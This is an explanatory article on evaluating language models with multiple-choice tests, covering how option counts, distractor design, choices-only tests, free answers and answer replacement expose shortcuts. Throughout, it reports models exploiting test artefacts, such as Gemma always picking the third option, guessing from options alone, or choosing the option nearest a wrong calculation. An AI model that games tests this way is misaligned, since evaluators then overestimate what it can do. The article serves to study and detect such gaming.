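In a 2026 test of 3D reasoning, researchers showed models two views of an object made of small cubes and asked how many cubes it had. In one version, the models had five options, and the researchers deliberately made the right number the third option every time. The models scored 39 points higher on average in this version than when they had to produce the number themselves. When the researchers took the pictures away, Gemma 4 31B chose the third option on every question and scored 100%.

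Shuffling the options would stop a model from relying on the third position. It wouldn't help if the wrong numbers were spread evenly above and below the right one, because the model could pick the middle value. If the evaluator kept adding one wrong number at each end, the model would score 100% with seven, nine or eleven options, and its accuracy curve would be flat. The evaluator could detect this by also running the test without the picture at each option count.

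Some visual puzzles contain a cue to the right answer that gets stronger as the list of answer options grows. RAVEN is a large set of computer-made puzzles in which the solver picks one of eight figures to complete a pattern. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) explains that RAVEN's makers created each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer, so the right answer is the option most like all the others. In an example from *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* (2023), seven of the eight figures are squares, seven are big, and four are crimson while the others all have different colours. Anyone can work out from the options alone that the answer is the big crimson square.

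Picking the option with the most common features doesn't work when there are only two options, because they differ in one feature and either could be the original. It works better with more options. Suppose there are k options, each wrong option changes one of three features at random to a value no other option has, and the model guesses if there is a tie. Ties happen only when every wrong option changes the same feature, which has probability (1/3)^(k−2).

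| Option count | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most common features | 50% | 78% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Blind guess | 50% | 33% | 25% | 12.5% |

Accuracy rises as distractors are added. Knowing the answer, eliminating wrong options or guessing can't produce this rise, so it is a strong sign that the options themselves give away the answer. If a model uses the options this way on some questions and guesses on others, the rise and fall in accuracy could cancel out, leaving a flat curve that hides both.

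Later versions of RAVEN have new lists of options. In one version, the makers chose three features, gave each one alternative to its correct value, and used all eight combinations as options. Each value appears in four of the eight options, so a model can't find the answer by picking the most common values. An evaluator can shorten these lists by deleting wrong options at random. Any remaining option could equally well have been the right answer, so the shorter list doesn't reveal the answer either.

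Eight-option puzzles like these would suit a test that varies the number of options in each puzzle, but it wouldn't work to compare different puzzles that already have different numbers of options. *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,613 visual puzzles. Most have four options, and only the 174 from Mensa and Raven tests have six to eight. The best of the 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored 27% overall, while random guessing would score about 24% and people averaged 69%. With model scores that close to chance, plotting accuracy against the number of options would have shown little anyway.

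### Four class names or a thousand

Image classification allows much longer lists. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, such as "suspension bridge" and "sunglasses". In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave five models a choice of four class names, and gave four of those models the full list of 1,000. Two list lengths are too few for a full curve, but comparing them shows what changes when a list gets very long.

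When a model must choose among 1,000 names for a photograph, blind guessing scores 0.1%, so lucky guesses hardly matter. Most of the wrong names are also easy to rule out. A model may well confuse a suspension bridge with a steel arch bridge, but it won't confuse one with a T-shirt. The choice of wrong options can matter more than their number. Kisel and colleagues found that four-option scores dropped by 10 to 15 points when they replaced random wrong names with ones that another image classifier often confuses with the right answer. By comparison, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest loses only six points when the list grows from four options to ten.

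The long list also has more than one right answer for many photographs. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 of them and found that 38% show objects from several classes. They could make sure that none of the wrong names fitted the picture when they offered four options, but the full list of 1,000 includes every correct name. GPT-4o scored 75.4% with the full list under the original labels and 81.3% when any correct name counted, so about six percentage points of its measured error came from the original labels.

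About 4% of the photographs fit no class, and Kisel and colleagues count any answer to these as right. This adds about four percentage points to a model's accuracy, however many class names it can choose from. In an option-count test, those points would look the same as firm knowledge, so it would be better to leave these photographs out.

When the list is long, models also start to answer with names that aren't on it, which Kisel and colleagues didn't see with four options. When they replaced each of these names with the closest one on the list, LLaVA-OneVision's score under the new labels rose from 52.8% to 62.8%, Qwen3-VL's from 71.4% to 74.4% and GPT-4o's from 81.3% to 82.4%. At least ten points of LLaVA-OneVision's apparent failure with the long list therefore came from how it worded its answers.

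To plot accuracy against the number of options, an evaluator could build random nested sets of 4, 10, 100 and 1,000 names for each photograph, leaving out any other name that fits the picture. The longest list would then have slightly fewer than 1,000 names for some photographs. The evaluator could report replies outside the list separately.

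## Checking the curve against other tests

Suppose an evaluator varies the number of options, with checked distractors and balanced answer positions, and a model scores 84% with four options and 83% with twenty. Blind guessing can't produce that curve. But the model may have worked out the answers, remembered them, tried each option until one fitted, or followed a cue found only in the correct option. All four would produce much the same curve, so adding questions or options won't distinguish them. Their results should differ when the evaluator hides the question, hides the options, removes the correct option or changes the numbers in the question.

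A steep fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. It can come from partial knowledge, a second right answer among the distractors, or trouble with long lists. The wrong options that the model picks are often the best evidence of which cause is responsible.

### Hiding the question

In a choices-only test, the model sees the options without the question. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model scores 1/k on average, whatever it knows about the subject.

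Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

| Test | Options | Accuracy without the question | Chance level | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | up to 10 | 34% | about 10.3% | 26% |
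| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | 41% | 10.8% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | up to 10 | 51% | 12.8% | 44% |

After correction, the three ten-option tests leak more than MMLU does. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the distractors language models wrote for such tests are the cause. The MMMU-Pro figure may be too high, because they pooled its typed and screenshot versions, which contain the same questions. If they split that pool at random, some test questions also appeared in the training half.

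Training teaches a model cues that it might otherwise never use. Without this training, the same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. Raman and colleagues also used models without it, and most of them did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's after correction for chance, the opposite of Chandak and colleagues' result. Both results can be right, because distractors written by a single model probably share a style that a classifier learns from thousands of examples, while a model given the options for the first time has to rely on general knowledge. For a sweep, the tested model's score without this training is more relevant, and a trained classifier's score shows how much there is to exploit.

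Recent models can answer many questions correctly from the options alone, without being trained to do so. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a test of school science. Every model beat chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, where most questions have four options. Writing out reasoning significantly raised accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 or 27 (the paper gives both figures) when the models could see the question.

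To find out how the models did it, Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 pieces of written reasoning from three models on ARC. Some relied on superficial cues. One ARC question asks what best demonstrates an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, picked the car engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the glass bottle.

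More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false statements, or guessed the missing question and answered it. The guessed question had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time when the model then chose the correct option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question isn't always a fault in the test or the model, since reconstructing a question takes knowledge that the test is meant to measure. This is a fair reason not to discard every question that a model can answer this way. It helps less in interpreting an option-count curve, because a model that needs the options to work out what to look for may fail when a user asks the question without them. The written reasoning passed three consistency checks, but it is still imperfect evidence of how a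 model reached its choice. Some models may also have seen the tests in training. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

An evaluator should run the choices-only test, which leaves out the question, at every option count. If only the correct option contains a cue that gives it away, accuracy on this test stays level as the evaluator adds distractors. If the model guesses the question from the options, a longer list may even make the question easier to guess.

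The two scores also limit how much the options alone can explain. If a model scores 84% with the question and 50% without it, at least 34% of the items are ones it gets right only when it sees the question. The other 50% it answers correctly are uncertain, because a model that can find the correct answer from the options alone may still have solved the problem when it saw the question. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only slightly higher with the question than without it when they answered directly, so the options could account for most of their success in that setting. Reasoning before answering widened the gap noticeably.

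### Hiding the options

A choices-only test doesn't detect models that find the answer by checking each option against the question. Suppose the question asks for a whole number x with x³ + x = 30, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model can't identify the answer from the options alone, but even if it can't solve the equation, it can try each number and find that 27 + 3 is 30. This works as reliably with twenty options as with four, so the model's curve is flat. To detect this, the evaluator has to hide the options and ask for the answer.

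In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Raman and colleagues made this comparison on questions whose answers a script could check. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without them. OpenAI's o3 was less affected. It scored 77% without options, so it could have gained at most 23 points.

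Lucky guesses are too rare to explain gains of 30 to 40 points. A model that answers half the questions freely and guesses among four options on the rest gains only 12.5 points. Raman and colleagues remove this luck with a measure they call exploitation:

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − free-answer accuracy × (1 − 1/k).

If *a* is the free-answer accuracy, this rearranges to

exploitation = accuracy with options − [*a* + (1 − *a*)/k].

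The part in square brackets is the know-or-guess formula. Exploitation is therefore how far the measured score lies above the know-or-guess curve, with *a* measured directly instead of fitted, which makes it useful alongside a sweep. If the model from the start of this section answers 60% of the questions correctly without seeing options, it should score 70% with four options and 62% with twenty. Its actual scores of 84% and 83% are 14 and 21 points higher, so the options must be helping it, even though its curve looks like that of a model that knows five answers in six.

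Part of the 30 to 40 points may come from the marking. Raman and colleagues' script marks a free answer correct only if it matches the reference as a number, a formula or a short text, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The comparison also works for only some questions. Removing questions that refer to their options, with phrases such as "Which of the following", cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130, and the script's requirements then removed more.

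### Options that rescue a wrong calculation

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used numerical problems, which avoided most of the trouble with wording. They took 670 problems from an existing test of atmospheric science, made from 67 templates with ten sets of numbers each. In one version, the model chose among four options. In the other, it saw no options and wrote a short program, which the researchers ran before comparing the result with the answer key.

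After correction for chance, the six models scored 20 to 39 points higher with options than without, even when Ran and colleagues accepted any computed value within 20% of the key. Part of this gap came from faulty questions. An audit rejected 19 of the 67 templates because their keys were wrong or their wording was ambiguous. The table gives the results on the 480 remaining problems for the three models that Ran and colleagues tested in both versions.

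| Model | Computed answer | Know-or-guess predicts with 4 options | Measured with 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 84.9% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.0% | 76.8% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |

All three models scored 9 to 20 points above the prediction. Having to write a program doesn't seem to be the reason, because strong models did about as well with a program as with written reasoning on Ran and colleagues' own 436 problems.

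The published percentages imply that Gemini chose the keyed option on 89% of the rejected problems but computed a value close to the key on only 17%. For GPT-5.5, the figures are 66% and 13%. A model that ignored the answer options until it had an answer would be very unlikely to choose the keyed option so often when it so rarely computed a value close to it.

The models' replies show one way this happens. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model often reached the same value on the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option. Some replies even included a note that the computed value wasn't on the list. Ran and colleagues don't say how often this happened. In Raman and colleagues' tests, when a reasoning model got a question right with options but wrong without them, it had picked the option closest to its answer without options about 23% of the time. Most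 of the gain must therefore have come from something else, such as trying out the options.

When testing a model with different numbers of options, the evaluator can first save its answer to each numerical question without options, then check whether it later chooses the option nearest to that answer. A model whose original answer was wrong can still choose correctly this way, but this becomes rarer as distractors are added close to the correct answer.

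### Reasoning first and choosing second

Free answers are hard to mark when the wording can vary. As a compromise, Raman and colleagues had models reason about the question without the options, then showed them the options and allowed only a single letter in reply. The model has to reach an answer first and has no room to try the options one by one afterwards. The second step mostly matches that answer to a letter, so the score stays close to what the model can do without the options.

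When a model answers before seeing the options, its score still includes some luck, because it has to pick a letter even if its answer isn't listed. It can also lose marks by picking a letter that doesn't match its answer. Raman and colleagues allowed for this by counting a question as right if either the free answer or the chosen letter was right. They then subtracted 1/k from this score, and subtracted each model's choices-only score from its score with the options shown first. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better with the options first. Because the subtraction removed what the models could get from the options alone, the remaining gain must come from using the question and the options together, as in the equation example.

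An evaluator can build a sweep on the same idea. The model reasons about each question once, and the evaluator saves that reasoning and presents it with lists of 2, 4, 10 and 20 options. Because the reasoning is identical, any difference between the scores comes from how the model chooses an option. The evaluator knows which of the model's computed answers were right and which of the wrong ones appear on each list, so the earlier formula for a model that computes an answer before looking for it has no free parameters. A score above the formula's prediction suggests that the model sometimes computed a wrong answer that wasn't listed, chose the nearest option, and got the question right.

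Many reasoning models can't do the second step as intended, because they always reason before replying and may start reasoning again once they see the list. Raman and colleagues could turn reasoning off for the Qwen3 models, but not for most of the others. For those, a script can replace the model in the second step. It looks for the model's free answer on the list and marks the question wrong if it isn't there.

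### Taking away the right answer

Replacing the key with "none of the others" tests whether a model can tell that the right answer is missing. The table shows what four kinds of model would score with the key present and with the phrase in its place. The eliminating model is assumed to pick the phrase only after rejecting every distractor.

| Way of answering | Key present, k = 4 → 10 | Key replaced, k = 4 → 10 |
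|---|---|---|
| Knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest | 75% → 70% | 75% → 70% |
| Rules out each distractor with probability 0.81 | 75% → 46% | 53% → 15% |
| Follows a cue that only the key has | 100% → 100% | 25% → 10% |
| Tries every option and never makes a mistake | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Replacing the key exposes a model that follows a cue, because this also removes the cue. It also separates elimination from knowledge more sharply than the ordinary curve, since the model has to reject all k − 1 distractors to score. It doesn't expose a model that tries every option, so the evaluator still needs free answers to detect one.

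These predictions assume that the model neither favors nor avoids the phrase, and the evidence on that is mixed. Sánchez Salido and colleagues found that models avoided it. In Raman and colleagues' choices-only test, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated the missing question as a trick. They were more selective when the question was visible. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose the phrase on 58% of the questions where it was right and only 6% of those where it was wrong. Evaluators should report both rates to catch a model that always picks the phrase.

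Replacing the original answer with "none of the others" works only if the original answer is definitely right. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) restricts the replacement to questions such as "What is 2 + 2?" or "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" If a question asks for the best of several treatments, removing the best one makes the second best a reasonable answer, so "none of the others" may be wrong.

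### Telling memory from calculation

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested whether the replacement detects memorised answers by running it on MMLU and on a private Spanish university-entrance exam. The models had almost certainly never seen the private questions, yet their accuracy fell by an average of 50% on that exam, compared with 57% on MMLU. If memorised questions were the main cause, the loss on the private exam should have been much smaller. Most of the loss probably reflects the models' difficulty rejecting every option, or their reluctance to choose the phrase.

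Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, give a more cautious account of the same kind of experiment. They still see partial effects of earlier exposure in the larger losses on public questions. But they describe the differences between original and translated questions as minimal, whereas the earlier paper treated them as a sign of memorisation.

Changing the question's details is a more direct test of memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text a model has seen before, which typically works only if the wording has changed little. A model that has only a stored answer should therefore fail when the numbers are changed.

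Ran and colleagues made five new versions of each of 346 problems by changing the numbers, and five new versions of each of the full 436 by changing only the wording. None of their 16 model set-ups did significantly worse on either kind than on the originals. Remembering the originals could have raised accuracy by up to about two points without the test detecting it, but not by enough to explain accuracies above 90%.

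They also checked whether models gave a problem's original answer after the numbers had changed and that answer was no longer correct. This suggests that the model was repeating the textbook's answer from memory. They found 12 leaked problems, counting a problem only if at least two models made this mistake and also solved the original version. An evaluator can include the original answer as a distractor for the changed problem at every option count and measure how often the model picks it. Questions about facts are harder to vary in this way, and they may require only recall.

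### Which wrong options the model picks

A test score shows how often a model is wrong but not which wrong answers it chose. If a model guesses uniformly whenever it doesn't know the answer, its wrong answers should be spread evenly over the distractors. A model with partial knowledge should avoid the obviously false distractors and choose the same few repeatedly.

To see the difference, an evaluator can ask every question twice with the options reshuffled and look at the questions the model missed both times. A uniform guesser repeats the same wrong option with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 33% with four options and 11% with ten. If one of nine distractors attracts half of the model's errors and the other eight share the rest equally, the probability is

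0.5² + 8 × 0.0625² = 28%.

With 200 such questions, a uniform guesser would repeat itself on about 22, give or take four or five, and the other model on about 56.

A match rate near 11% doesn't prove that the model is guessing. A model that compares impressions will also spread its errors evenly if all the distractors are equally plausible, and only its second choices would show that it had some information about the answer. A high rate rules out uniform guessing but may come from a fixed preference for, say, the longest option.

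Comparing many models helps to separate such a preference from partial knowledge. Fei and colleagues start from a formula that the psychologist R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, which gives every option a weight of

exp(*c* + *dθ*),

where *θ* is the ability of the test-taker, *c* is the option's general appeal and *d* is how that appeal changes with ability. The chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For two distractors, 1 and 2, the ratio of their chances is

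exp((*c*₁ − *c*₂) + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)*θ*).

If models guess uniformly, all distractors have the same *c* and the same *d*, and the ratio is always 1. If models share a bias unrelated to ability, the values of *c* differ but those of *d* don't, so the ratio is the same for weak and strong models. If the values of *d* differ, the ratio changes with ability. For example, with equal values of *c* and a difference in *d* of 1, a model one unit below average picks the first distractor 0.37 times as often as the second, and a model one unit above average picks it 2.7 times as often. Partial knowledge can explain such a change, unlike uniform guessing or a shared bias.

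Fei and colleagues found distractors of this last kind in all 14 tests they studied. For 48 models that people had ranked by comparing free-form replies, the resulting estimates of ability correlated better with the human ranking (0.92) than plain accuracy did (0.87).

The main limitation is that the models answered without written reasoning, and models that reason may make different mistakes. Some of the 189 models also come from the same families and may have learned the same errors from similar training text. As in exams for people, a distractor that mostly strong models choose may be a second right answer.

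Raman and colleagues found that the distractor a model chooses often misrepresents its actual error, and the rescues in Ran and colleagues' study suggest why. A model whose calculation is off by a factor of three may pick the closest option, even if the test maker wrote that option to catch a sign error. The spread of wrong answers can show that a model isn't guessing uniformly, but the evaluator has to read the reasoning to learn what went wrong.

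### Should free answers replace the options?

If hiding the options is informative, evaluators could drop multiple choice altogether. Chandak and colleagues argue for this and propose answer matching, in which the model answers the question without seeing any options and a second language model checks whether the reply means the same as a reference answer.

They tested the idea on hard mathematics problems, whose free answers a program can check reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance.

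| How the test marks the model | Agreement with correct marking (π) |
|---|---|
| A small model matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| The model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| The model chooses among all the options | 0.26 |

In 85% of its errors, ordinary multiple choice gave credit to a model that couldn't produce the answer itself. Accepting or rejecting options separately (third row) gave about 50% accuracy, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model could answer. A fitted value of *a* can also match free-answer accuracy by coincidence, so an evaluator should compare the results question by question.

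On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, people marked 800 replies by hand. Recent matching models agreed with these markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another. Switching from multiple choice to free-form answers also changed the rankings. Gemma 3 27B, for example, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Free-form answers cost no more to collect, because models write longer replies when they see options, often solving the problem first and then starting again if their result isn't listed.

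In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur and colleagues argue more broadly for having models construct and explain their answers, because choosing from a list resembles few of the tasks people use language models for and can't fully test what a model knows.

Multiple choice still has several advantages. More than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues examined were unsuitable for free answers, because they were too vague without their options or had several right answers. The rest were mostly in science and mathematics. A matching model might also accept a vague reply or one that lists several answers, a possibility Chandak and colleagues didn't test. They suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the free-answer score, so that readers can spot a suspiciously high free-answer score. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) acknowledges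 that multiple choice remains appealing because its scoring is clear and objective. Some questions, like those in ArchitectureIQ, can't be asked without a list of candidates.

For short questions with one definite answer, free answers test solving more directly than a sweep over the number of options, which mainly adds a check on what happens when options are present. The sweep is more useful when a test needs its options. Even then, if some of the questions can be asked without options, free answers to those give a measured *a* to compare with the fitted one.

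### Matching the curve to a test

The table starts from the shape of the curve. Each row gives one possible cause and the result that would support it.

| Curve as options are added | Possible cause | Test, and the result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The model works out the answer | Free answers, with the original numbers and new ones: accuracy stays close to the curve |
| Flat | The model remembers the answer | New numbers: accuracy drops, and the model often gives the old answer |
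| Flat | Only the key has a certain cue | Choices-only test: accuracy stays well above chance at every option count |
| Flat | The model tries each option | Free answers: accuracy is far below the curve, while choices-only accuracy is near chance |
| Flat, well below 100% | The model makes the same mistakes every time | Wrong choices: it picks the same distractor at every option count |
| Flat after the first few options | The added distractors are too weak | Wrong choices: the model almost never picks an added option |
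| Falls along the know-or-guess curve | The model knows or guesses | Free answers match the fitted *a*, and second choices are right about 1/(k − 1) of the time |
| Falls along the know-or-guess curve | A rule of thumb works on some questions | Change a condition so that another option becomes right, as in ArchitectureIQ: the model keeps its old answer |
| Falls faster | The model has partial knowledge | Second choices: they are right much more often than 1/(k − 1) |
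| Falls faster | Some distractors are also right | Specialists judge the options that the model chose: they accept many of them |
| Falls faster | Long lists cause trouble | Very easy questions: accuracy falls on these too |
| Rises | The options give the key away | Choices-only test: accuracy rises in the same way |
| Any shape, on a test with images | The model answers from the text | Remove the image: accuracy hardly changes |
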